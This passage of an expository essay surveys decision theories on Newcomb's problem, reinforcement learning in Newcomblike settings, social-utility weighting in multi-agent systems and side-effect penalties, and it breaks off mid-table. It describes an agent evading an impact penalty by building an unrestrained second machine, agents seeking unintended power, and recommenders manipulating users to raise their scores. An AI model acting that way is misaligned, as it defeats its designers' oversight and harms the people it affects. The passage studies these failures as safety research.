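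These answers conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, because conditioning favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%. A POMDP agent takes both boxes, because its model includes the contents of the opaque box in the hidden state, and its belief about that state is the same whichever action it is considering.

The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that one version of the prisoner's dilemma is Newcomb's problem with another agent's choice in place of the prediction. Two agents who reason in exactly the same way, and know it, sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Neither agent's choice can affect the other's, so by causal reasoning defecting is better by $1,000 whatever the other does.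 If both agents reason this way, they get $1,000 each. If they instead condition on their own choices, each expects the other to choose as it does, so both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

### Three decision theories

These two ways of reasoning are the basis of causal and evidential decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose a third theory. All three tell the agent to maximise expected utility, but they calculate it differently. With V for the utility the agent receives, the value of action a is:

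- E[V | a] in evidential decision theory, where the agent conditions on the action.
- E[V | do(a)] in causal decision theory, where it intervenes on the action.
- E[V | do(F = a)] in functional decision theory, where F is the output of the agent's decision procedure and the agent intervenes on that output.

Topper (2020) describes the three theories in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* as different ways of building a hypothetical world in which the agent takes the action. In ordinary problems the three worlds are the same. A robot vacuum cleaner that moves around a grid can use any of the theories, because its movements are correlated only with things they cause.

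The case for causal theory is that the boxes' contents are already settled, so an agent that leaves the transparent box behind gives up $1,000 for nothing, whatever the opaque box holds. Arguments of this form can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying makes him more likely to pass. Taking the transparent box has no such influence on what the opaque box contains.

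The smoking lesion problem also supports causal theory. In this problem, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. People with the lesion have a 99% chance of cancer, and others have a 1% chance. Smoking is worth 1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth 1,000,000. If half the population has the lesion, and 80% of people with it smoke compared with 20% of people without it, an agent that conditions on its choice values refraining at 794,000 and smoking at 207,000. It therefore gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news about its health. An agent that treats its choice as an intervention sees that smoking adds 1,000 and doesn't affect its chance of cancer.

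The standard reply to causal theorists is that people who take one box get rich. Against a 99% accurate predictor they average $990,000, while those who take two average $11,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and that anyone who found the opaque box empty would have been even worse off without the other $1,000. Some concede that it would be rational to become the sort of person who takes one box before the prediction is made. Yudkowsky and Soares think this concession is damaging because it means that, by the theory's own standard, its followers should stop following it. Committing in advance also takes foresight and may take resources.

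Sjölander complains that both sides claim better performance without defining it, and suggests comparing the average utility of a population after imposing each theory on it. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on when the theory is imposed. A theory that recommends one box makes people richer if it is imposed before the predictions, but if it is imposed afterwards, it can't affect the boxes' contents, and a theory that recommends two boxes gives everyone another $1,000.

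Evidential theory judges an action by the results that people who take it can expect, and doesn't require the agent to know what causes what. Its defenders answer the smoking lesion problem with what philosophers call the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices this desire already has evidence of the lesion. Smoking would add no further evidence, so the agent may as well smoke. Critics object that some agents don't know their own desires, or don't know how those desires lead to their choices. Awkwardly, the defence also implies that evidential theory tells an agent to take both boxes if it knows the beliefs and desires on which the predictor relied, because its choice is then no further evidence about the prediction. Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* develops a model of deliberation in which this happens. As the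 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the two theories may still disagree if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does.

Evidential theory also depends on what the agent believes about its own choice. An agent that is already certain it will take one box assigns probability zero to taking two, and it can't condition on an event with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that such an agent takes one box only because it expected to. If it had been certain it would take two, it would have taken two.

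Functional decision theory is meant to recommend taking one box, cooperating with a twin and still smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and a good predictor to two working calculators. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7,336 as the answer to 6,288 + 1,048, the other will too. So when the agent imagines deciding differently, it should also imagine a different prediction, which gives an expected payoff of 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two. When it imagines smoking, it keeps the presence of the lesion fixed, because the lesion isn't a model of the agent's reasoning.

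Functional decision theory differs from both causal and evidential decision theory in a problem that Derek Parfit devised. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take it to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the payment, but she can detect a lie with 99% accuracy. A causal or evidential agent knows that it will have nothing to gain by paying once it is in the city. It therefore can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves it behind. A functional agent would pay, so it can make the promise honestly and usually gets the ride.

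| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Refrain, unless the tickle defence applies | Smoke | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Keep the $1,000 | Keep the $1,000 | Pay |

MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option that the agent can see is worse. Suppose that both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that follows functional decision theory and sees both boxes full takes only the $1,000,000, though it could take $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who would take both boxes rarely see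 both full. That is true, but an agent that already sees two full boxes is no longer choosing how likely it is to see them. MacAskill may be asking which act is best now, while Yudkowsky and Soares are asking which policy is best to have.

MacAskill's other objection is that there may be no clear fact about whether two systems are running the same procedure. A predictor that runs a copy of a program's code clearly reproduces its reasoning, and one that relies on a person's age and education doesn't, but many cases lie in between. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have solved this. Their agent needs a diagram of everything that depends on the output of its decision procedure, and they say that how to derive such a diagram is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The agent must also consider what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had a different output, and nobody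 has a satisfactory general account of such reasoning.

The theory struggled to gain acceptance among academic philosophers. Schwarz writes in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and that he thinks the theory is wrong. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy*. Others would replace the older theories differently. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports causal theory but that examples from the philosopher Arif Ahmed support evidential theory, so neither gets every case right.

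### How the predictor works

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends causal theory by considering how the predictor could work. A fairly accurate predictor could exist today. It might examine people, look up facts such as their age and school grades, and use statistical patterns to guess what they will choose. This would be enough for causal and evidential theory to disagree. But Neal argues that in such an ordinary setting, it is clear that nothing the participant thinks while deliberating can affect the money, and that the rational choice is to take both boxes.

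Neal argues that near-perfect prediction is possible only if the predictor simulates the participant's thoughts. If a mind consists in the right kind of information processing, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experience as the real person, so a participant can't tell whether they are real or simulated. If they are simulated, their choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If a participant thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and wants the real person to get the money in either case, taking one box instead of two has an expected gain of $500,000 and an expected loss of $500. Causal theory then also recommends taking one box.

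Neal's argument reconciles causal theory with the intuition that one should take a single box when the predictor is almost infallible. It depends on a contested view of consciousness and, for human beings, on technology that doesn't exist. Simulating a program is much easier, because a predictor with access to the code can run it. But a predictor might also be able to predict a simple program by analysing its code without running it. The program could then be highly predictable without any chance that it was inside a simulation, and the argument wouldn't apply to it.

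### What learning agents do

Most artificial agents learn which actions to prefer from the rewards they receive, rather than choosing a decision theory. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what such agents learn when the environment responds to their policy. In its model, the Newcomblike decision process, rewards and transitions can depend on the policy, as in performative reinforcement learning. For example, other drivers treat a self-driving car differently once they know that it rarely takes risks, even on a day when it happens to drive aggressively.

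A value-based learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the long-run reward for each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee the agent's random choices. If the agent takes one box with probability x, the opaque box is full with probability x. Taking one box then yields 10x on average, and taking both yields 10x + 5. The policy's average reward is 5 + 5x, so the optimal policy is to always take one box, for a reward of 10.

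A value-based learner that keeps exploring can't settle on taking one box. Suppose it takes one box almost every time. The opaque box is then nearly always full, so when the agent occasionally tries both boxes, it gets about 15 instead of 10. It learns that two boxes are better and starts taking both more often. The predictor responds by leaving the opaque box empty more often, but two boxes still yield 5 more than one. The agent can settle only on always taking both boxes, for a reward of 5.

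Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states that the agent keeps visiting. A policy is ratifiable if, in each state, every action it takes has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent is following that policy. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, traces the idea to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who introduced it to deal with problems such as Newcomb's.

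The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the policy converges to one that sometimes takes an inferior action. As the policy converges, so does the environment's response to it, and the agent's Q-values approach the true values under the limiting policy. The inferior action therefore ends up with a lower Q-value than some other action. But the agent is greedy in the limit, meaning that its probability of taking an action with a lower Q-value shrinks to zero, so the limiting policy can't take the inferior action. The proof requires the Q-values to become accurate, which several standard algorithms achieve if the agent tries every action infinitely often and the environment responds continuously to its policy.

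A ratifiable policy is best in the environment that its own use brings about. If this holds in every state, the policy is also performatively stable. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is stable, but taking one box is performatively optimal. Bell and colleagues' theorem therefore shows that a known problem with retraining, that it can settle on a stable policy that isn't optimal, extends to agents that adjust their action values after each reward.

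Some ratifiable policies also earn more than others. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent who copies its policy, and both get 2 if they choose a, both get 1 if they choose b, and both get 0 if their choices differ. Always choosing a and always choosing b are both ratifiable, so a learner that starts with b may end up with half the possible reward. A third ratifiable policy chooses a with probability 1/3 and has an average reward of 2/3.

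Exploration usually helps a learner, but here it can do harm. An agent that stops exploring early enough may settle on taking one box, because it never gathers enough data to discover that taking both would yield more under its current policy. Better knowledge of its effects would have helped the agent in the earlier irrigation and price examples, but here the agent does worse if it learns this true fact about single actions, because its Q-values can't represent the more important fact that the boxes' contents depend on its policy.

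A learner may also fail to settle on any policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted which of two cities the agent will be in and is waiting there. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if it doesn't. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal and has an average reward of 5. One common kind of learner gives most of its probability to whichever action looks best, so it never settles on an even split. It favours one city until Death has caught it there often enough, then switches to the other. Another common kind, the softmax learner, chooses each action with a probability that increases smoothly with its Q-value. In tests on a similar problem, it usually found the right mixture, provided it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which such learners almost surely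 never converge, although a ratifiable policy exists.

These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, trained ordinary learners on a Newcomb-like problem about repairing underwater oil leaks. Their predictor got each individual action right with a fixed probability. Repairing was worse whatever the prediction, but the learners repaired when the predictor's accuracy was well above 75%, as conditioning recommends. Bell and colleagues explain that an ordinary Markov decision process can represent such a predictor, because the average reward after each action already reflects how often the predictor foresees that action. In Newcomb's problem, a learner would find that taking one box is followed by a million 99% of the time, and would keep taking one box. If the predictor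 knows only the policy, it can fail to foresee an exploratory choice.

Self-driving cars and other deployed systems are probably closer to the second case, since people learn the systems' general habits but can't foresee every random choice. As one remedy, Bell and colleagues suggest estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. This avoids the problem in principle, but they leave open how practical it would be.

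### Choosing by the worst case

An agent that evaluates whole policies still needs a model of how the environment responds to them. Bayesian learning is reliable when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called realizability. This is hard to satisfy when the environment contains other agents as complicated as the agent modelling them. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework from AI safety research, addresses this by letting a single hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, and judges each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable member. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty" for cases where no probabilities can be justified.

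In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, presented the first working learner of this kind. Each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and an offset b. The value of a policy is

min [ λ × E_μ(reward) + b ]

where the minimum is over all members of the set. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent adds the expected reward from those histories to b instead of discarding it. This keeps its later choices consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. If the set has only one member, the method reduces to ordinary Bayesian learning, and in four simple test problems the two agents behaved identically.

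One test used a slot machine with two arms whose chances of paying out could change at every step in an unknown way. The first arm's chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. It can lose at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always pulls the first can lose 0.5. A Bayesian agent did worse, but it had an unfavourable prior, concentrated on a single pair of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the permitted range would also choose the second arm.

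They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the agent's policy. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the chance that the opaque box is full is

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

and the expected reward is ten times this chance, plus 1 − p for the transparent box. A higher p raises the reward when α is above 0.55 and lowers it when α is below 0.55. The agent took one box above this threshold and two boxes below it, which is optimal. At an accuracy of 0.99, one box is worth 9.9 and two boxes are worth 1.1.

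Aryal and colleagues present this as an advantage over classical decision theories, but the worst-case rule makes no difference in this test. The agent has nothing to learn, because it already knows the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the predictor responds. It succeeds because it compares whole policies using a formula that includes the predictor's response. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser with the same formula would make the same choice. The hard part for functional decision theory is working out what depends on the agent's decision procedure, and here the designers supplied that too.

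The last test is more informative about caution. One of two arms pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent must learn which is which. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The reported figures imply a 1% chance per pull, over 100 pulls. The table shows median regret, the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knew the true world. The Bayesian agents here choose whichever arm has the higher expected reward.

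| | 99% of worlds are risky | 1% of worlds are risky |
|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian agent | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian agent with the correct prior | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian agent that thinks 1% of worlds are risky | 609.6 | 0.4 (its prior is correct here) |

When nearly all worlds were risky, the overconfident Bayesian agent had a catastrophic loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. In the mostly safe setting, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution made it miss almost all the available gain, since always pulling the worse arm would give a regret of 40. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage also depends on how wrong the Bayesian agent's prior is. Once the agent knows which arm gives a reward more often, pulling that arm instead of the other loses an expected 9.6 in a risky world and gains an expected 0.4 in a safe one, so a Bayesian agent looking one pull ahead would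 avoid it if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%.

All these problems have a finite number of outcomes, no states to move between, and a small set of hypotheses that the designers chose. The agent never has to learn how a predictor responds to its policy. Aryal and colleagues also say that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of steps, so the agent has no guarantee that its average loss per step will shrink as it gains experience.

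## Effects on others that the agent's utility leaves out

The selfish irrigation controller with an accurate model pumped because its utility gave the neighbour's loss no weight. Suppose its designer makes it subtract w times the neighbour's expected loss from its own gain. Pumping is then worth 10 − 27w, so the controller holds back once w is above about 0.37. It doesn't have to value the neighbour as highly as itself, but the designer has to give it some weight, because it can't derive one from beliefs about wells or water.

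### Rules for helping

One early approach gave agents rules about when to help, rather than weights. Kalenka and Jennings's *On Social Attitudes* describes a warehouse where each forklift truck is an agent responsible for unloading the lorries at one bay. A "responsible" truck does only its own work. A "helpful" truck also assists others when it has time to spare, and a "cooperative" truck assists others in exchange for help with its own lorries.

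Suppose one truck takes 60 minutes to unload a lorry and two trucks take 30. Two lorries arrive together, one due to leave in 60 minutes and the other in 30. If both trucks are merely responsible, each unloads one lorry in 60 minutes, and the lorry due to leave first is 30 minutes late. Helpful trucks do no better, because neither has time to spare. Cooperative trucks unload the more urgent lorry together and then the other one, so both leave on time.

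The truck at the urgent bay takes a risk in this exchange, because a new lorry may arrive there while the truck is repaying the favour. A cautious truck would therefore ask for an open-ended agreement to keep helping each other as long as either might miss a deadline.

Rules like these need little information. A truck has to know the deadlines and who is free, but it doesn't estimate how much a late departure matters to anyone. It therefore can't decide whether to make its own lorry ten minutes late to save another from being an hour late. For such choices, Jennings and Campos (1997) proposed that an agent may take an action if the total benefit to itself and others exceeds the total loss. In *Socially Responsible Decision Making by Autonomous Agents*, Kalenka and Jennings (1999) tested a socially responsible principle in the warehouse and concluded that both the agent and the whole system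 could perform well under it.

### Weighted sums of individual and social utility

Hogg and Jennings, in *Variable Sociability in Agent-Based Decision Making*, turn the idea into a formula. Agent i chooses the action a with the highest value of

Wᵢ(a) = w_own uᵢ(a) + w_soc Σₖ u′ₖ(a)

where uᵢ is the agent's own utility, u′ₖ is its estimate of agent k's utility, and the sum runs over all the other agents. The formula comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved that if every individual's preferences and the social preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever all its members are, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't fix the weights, and it doesn't explain how to compare one agent's utility with another's.

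In the test setting, a simulation called Phoenix, six agents known as firebosses each guard part of a park. Each measures its utility by how little land it loses to fire, which makes comparison easy. A fireboss has one, two or three bulldozers and can ask to borrow more. The request and the bulldozer's journey both take time, and the loan leaves the lender less able to fight a fire that starts in its own area.

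Hogg and Jennings compared five pairs of weights. Suppose, for example, that moving one bulldozer would save the borrower 12 hectares and make the lender lose an expected 8. The table shows the value each type of agent would assign to asking for the bulldozer, and to lending it if asked.

| Type (own weight : social weight) | Asking | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish (1 : 0) | +12 | −8 |
| Selfish tendency (0.75 : 0.25) | +7 | −3 |
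| Balanced (0.5 : 0.5) | +2 | +2 |
| Social tendency (0.25 : 0.75) | −3 | +7 |
| Selfless (0 : 1) | −8 | +12 |

Lending the bulldozer would save the park 4 hectares. Selfish agents would ask for the loan but refuse each other's requests, while selfless agents would lend but never ask. If all the agents are of one type, the loan happens only if they are balanced, because only balanced agents maximise the total.

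The experimental results mostly match this arithmetic. When bulldozers were scarce, societies of selfish agents did badly, partly because they wasted time on requests that nobody would grant. Balanced agents lost the least land across the park. Selfless agents lost more than balanced ones but less than selfish ones, because they at least fought their own fires. When each agent had three bulldozers, the most that any single fire requires, the types differed much less.

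Surprisingly, agents with a social tendency did very badly individually when bulldozers were scarce. Hogg and Jennings attribute this to desperate requests that the others refused. By the formula, such an agent asks only if it expects to gain more than three times what the lender would lose, and refuses only if its own loss would be more than three times the borrower's gain. For one such agent to refuse another, their estimates of the ratio of gain to loss would therefore have to differ by a factor of at least nine. That could happen if the lender had a fire the borrower didn't know about. But the same type did well when measured by land lost across the whole park, which is the sum of the six agents' losses. Hogg and Jennings took the individual results from one sample agent, averaged over 12 random runs, so that agent may have been untypical.

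They also mixed the types. Adding selfish agents to a balanced society gradually lowered its performance. Adding a few to a selfless society improved its performance, because the newcomers asked for bulldozers that would otherwise have stood idle. Adding more left fewer willing lenders, and performance fell. The selfless agents suffered most, because they gave away equipment they needed.

Glass and Grosz (2003), in *Socially Conscious Decision-Making*, studied the related problem of agents whose commitments to a group conflict with their other intentions. According to Hogg and Jennings's summary of an early version of that work, agents that balanced pay against "brownie points" for group work did better than agents with a very strong commitment to the group.

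### Deciding with little time or information

A fireboss doesn't have access to another's utility function, so it has to estimate one from their interactions. It also has to calculate how each option affects everyone else, which Hogg and Jennings think is feasible with tens of agents but usually not with hundreds. They also varied how quickly the agents could make decisions. They don't show those results, but describe them as similar to the results with fewer bulldozers.

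Hogg and Jennings's (2001) remedy, in *Socially Intelligent Reasoning for Autonomous Agents*, was to let the agent adjust how social it is. They added a controller that uses the number of bulldozers, the weather and the severity of the fire to set the weights and choose which other agents to ask and which to include in the sum. In a serious fire, the agent leaves most of the others out and acts sooner. Agents with the controller lost less land than balanced or selfish ones at every level of equipment, both individually and in total, and in some settings the individual improvement was almost 50%. The controller changes several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from considering fewer neighbours.

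In a further version, each fireboss learned from past replies who was likely to lend. Performance improved again, except that a lone learner among selfish agents had little to gain because nobody would lend to it.

The problem with this shortcut is that the controller favours neighbours who are likely to be useful, both when it decides whom to ask and when it decides whose welfare to count. In the park this did no visible damage, because an agent usually affects a neighbour by borrowing from it. But the irrigation controller's neighbour has nothing to lend, so a controller that left unhelpful neighbours out of its calculation would ignore the neighbour whose well it was about to empty.

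Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby (2008), in *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, object to imposing any social welfare function because it overrides the agents' autonomy. In their model, an agent's preferences can depend on what others prefer, and no agent has to give way in every situation. For example, fireboss A might score asking C for a bulldozer at 0.9 if C would rather lend it and 0.1 if C would rather keep it. If C scores lending at 0.2 and keeping at 0.8, A's overall score for asking is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. If C has no fire and scores lending at 0.9, A's score for asking rises to 0.82. Archibald and colleagues derive from their axioms that the scores combine exactly as probabilities do.

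This lets A be considerate when it matters to C without always putting C first. But it doesn't reduce the information A needs, because someone still has to specify A's preferences for each thing C might want.

### The River Crossing Dilemma

Barnes and colleagues studied agents that have no information about others. In their River Crossing Dilemma, two agents share a grid divided by a river. Each must collect two objects worth 0.5 each, one from each bank. Crossing safely requires a bridge of two stones, and an agent loses 0.1 for placing one stone or 0.3 for placing two. If each agent places one stone, both get 0.9. If one agent builds the whole bridge, it gets 0.7 and the other gets 1.0.

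The freeloader doesn't make the builder worse off than it would be alone, but their combined payoff is 1.7 instead of 1.8. Balanced agents that understood the game would therefore share the bridge. Selfish agents might do so too, because if the other agent has placed one stone and won't place another, adding the second raises an agent's own payoff from 0.5 to 0.9.

These agents can't see each other. Each is a small neural network whose inputs include the type of ground it is on, whether it is carrying a stone, and whether a half-built bridge exists. The networks improve by evolution, not by learning during their lives. Each agent has a population of 25 networks. In every generation, three of them attempt the task, and an offspring of the best two replaces the worst.

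Barnes and colleagues first evolved ten agents alone, and all ten mastered the task. They then put these agents in 30 pairs and continued evolving them for 1,500,000 generations. In every pair, at least one agent lost the ability to cross alone. Usually one came to depend on the other's stones. In the most unstable pair, one agent's best payoff kept swinging between 0.9 and 0.4, the payoff for placing a stone and collecting only one object.

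The proposed remedy is "traditional action", doing what most others do. One time in ten, the population receives a network whose decision-making weights are the medians across the whole population, instead of an offspring. With this change, the most unstable pair settled on sharing the bridge. Another pair went through about 100,000 generations in which neither agent could cross, which had not happened without the change. In most pairs, one agent still exploited the other.

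A larger test used 100 agents that started from random weights, each with a random partner. For comparison, Barnes and colleagues also tried adding a completely random network one time in ten.

| Agents in pairs | Standard evolution | Traditional action | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of payoff over time (median) | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.041 |
| Total change in payoff (median) | 4.6 | 2.7 | 85.1 |
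| Number of changes in payoff (median) | 10 | 7.5 | 187.5 |
| Final payoff (mean) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Traditional action made evolution less volatile on all three measures. The reduction was statistically significant for the standard deviation, but for the number of changes it was significant only on a one-sided test. Final payoffs did not differ significantly, and Barnes and colleagues describe the overall result as lower volatility "without sacrificing fitness".

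That description is too favourable, because many of these agents never solved the task. An agent gets 0.5 for picking up the object on its own bank and ignoring the river. The median final payoff was 0.6 under standard evolution and 0.5 with traditional action, so at least half of each group ended without both objects. When the same agents evolved alone, their average payoffs imply that only 23 of the 100 learned to cross under standard evolution and 17 with traditional action. All 100 did with random networks. A payoff stuck at 0.5 is very stable, so some of the low volatility may come from agents that never earned more than that.

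More importantly for the critics' complaint, traditional action takes into account only the agent's own population of networks. The median network contains no information about the partner across the river. Traditional action can make an agent less sensitive to interference from others, but the agent still has no model of its impact on them and gives no weight to the interference it causes.

### Penalties for side effects

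Weighted sums require the agent to know who might suffer and how much. Researchers have also studied whether an agent can avoid damage without this knowledge by keeping its unnecessary effects small. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus a penalty for how far it has moved the world from a baseline, the state the world would otherwise have been in.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain. If the agent is in state s and the baseline state is s′, the penalty is

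β × (1/|S|) Σ_y max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sum counts every state that has become harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline.

Suppose the farm has four possible states, because the well is full or dry and the irrigation gate is open or shut. The controller can move the gate freely, but a dry well stays dry. It can reach all four states when the well is full but only two when the well is dry, so drying up the well has a penalty of β/2. Pumping dries up the well 90% of the time, so its expected penalty is 0.45β. Pumping gains 10, so the controller doesn't pump if β is above about 22. Opening the gate has no penalty, because the controller can shut it again.

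The controller now protects the well, although it has no information that the neighbour exists. It would protect a disused well just as much. If pumping poisoned the water for a week and the well then recovered, the penalty might be small or zero, however much the neighbour had suffered.

Much depends on the baseline, and each of the usual choices has a characteristic failure:

- The baseline can be the starting state. If the neighbour then decides to fill in the well, the controller incurs a penalty for a change it didn't make, so it has a reason to stop him. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.
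- The baseline can be the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This removes the penalty for the neighbour's decision, but it can encourage the agent to undo its own good work. In one test, a robot earns a reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. Without the robot the vase would be broken, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back.
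- The baseline can be the result of doing nothing for the latest step only. The rescued vase is then part of the new baseline, and the robot has no reason to break it. But it also has no reason to repair its own damage. If it opens a door and the wind will blow over a vase unless it closes the door again, a penalty that looks ahead applies when it opens the door, and closing the door earns nothing back.

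Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli's *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), uses the stepwise baseline but measures change differently. The designer gives the agent n auxiliary goals, which it isn't supposed to pursue. For each goal i, the agent estimates Qᵢ(s, a), how well it could achieve the goal after taking action a in state s. With ∅ for doing nothing, and leaving aside a scaling factor, its reward becomes

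R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Suppose one auxiliary goal is to have water in the well, on which the controller could achieve 100 by waiting but an expected 10 by pumping. Another is to have grain in the barn, on which it could achieve 50 by waiting and 60 by pumping. The average change is (90 + 10)/2 = 50, so the controller waits if λ is above 0.2. The increase in grain counts against pumping as much as an equal loss would. Penalising increases is deliberate, because an agent that greatly increases what it can achieve may be gaining power its designers never intended. However, this also discourages large benefits.

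Turner and colleagues found that the method worked in small grid worlds even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried it in SafeLife, a much larger set of puzzles in which careless moves can destroy patterns of living cells. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent still completed its tasks and avoided many of the side effects that an ordinary learner caused.

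The researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out a loophole in this measure. It tracks only what the agent itself could achieve, so the agent might build a second machine that pursues the main goal without restraint while keeping the agent's abilities near the baseline. The penalty would then be small even though the world changed a great deal.

*Be Considerate* (2022), by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, adds other agents' expected future rewards to the agent's own, using a probability distribution over what those others might want. This is close to Hogg and Jennings's weighted sum, and it distinguishes a well that someone needs from one that nobody uses. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility preservation to agents that hold beliefs about a hidden state. It ranks low impact below deference to humans but above the task, so no gain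 on the task can outweigh low impact. This removes the need to find the right λ, but the agent may give up a large benefit to avoid a trivial effect.

### Whether a better utility function would be enough

All these remedies are themselves utility functions. Hogg and Jennings's agent maximises W, and a penalised agent maximises its reward minus the penalty. A defender of the standard model can therefore argue that nothing would need adding if the designers had written the correct utility function to begin with. Hogg and Jennings accept that a single function could hold all the social information. They keep the parts separate because the designers need to know how and why the agent reasons as it does, and a single function would hide this.

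This is a sensible engineering reason, but the stronger reply is that designers can't list every effect in advance. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment implicitly treats everything else as worthless. A maximiser will then sacrifice any amount of what the designer left out for a tiny gain in its objective. If two pumping schedules give the same harvest and one uses a litre less fuel, the selfish controller chooses that one even if it empties the well. An agent whose objective covers 99% of what matters may still be unsafe, because it may find its savings in the remaining 1%.

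Designers can correct a utility function when they notice a mistake, but correcting the controller's utility after the well has dried up doesn't bring the water back. This is why the penalties concentrate on what the agent can still reach or achieve. A penalty that kept the well full would have given the neighbour time to complain and the designers time to correct the utility.

Designers who use these penalties still have to choose the baseline, the strength of the penalty, what counts as a state and, for attainable utility preservation, the auxiliary goals. If the controller's states describe only its own fields, they don't distinguish a dry well from a full one, and the penalty for emptying the well is zero. The case for penalties is that a few general choices may cover many effects nobody thought of, but so far most of the evidence for this comes from grid worlds.

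A penalty also can't make up for a bad prediction. The benevolent controller that assumed pumping didn't affect the well would calculate no penalty for pumping.

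## When an agent gains by changing its environment

An agent that predicts its effects accurately can also exploit them. Suppose a news site scores its recommender by how well it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by learning what people like. It can also narrow their tastes until they are easy to predict, or drive away users with unusual tastes, and a performatively optimal policy would do both if that raised its score. Researchers in AI safety have therefore raised the opposite worry to that of Barnes and colleagues, that an agent may score well by altering its users, its data or its feedback.

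### Changing the data instead of predicting it

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study auto-induced distributional shift, their term for changes in the data that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Such shifts can be desirable. For example, the designers of a collision alarm want it to make collisions rarer, even though many of its warnings then don't come true. A shift is a problem when it raises the algorithm's score in a way the designers didn't intend.

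An incentive can exist without the learner finding it. For example, a recommender that considers only the next click cannot discover that it could gain by changing its audience. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and worry that designers may unknowingly rely on it staying hidden, then reveal it by changing the training method.

One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

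| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
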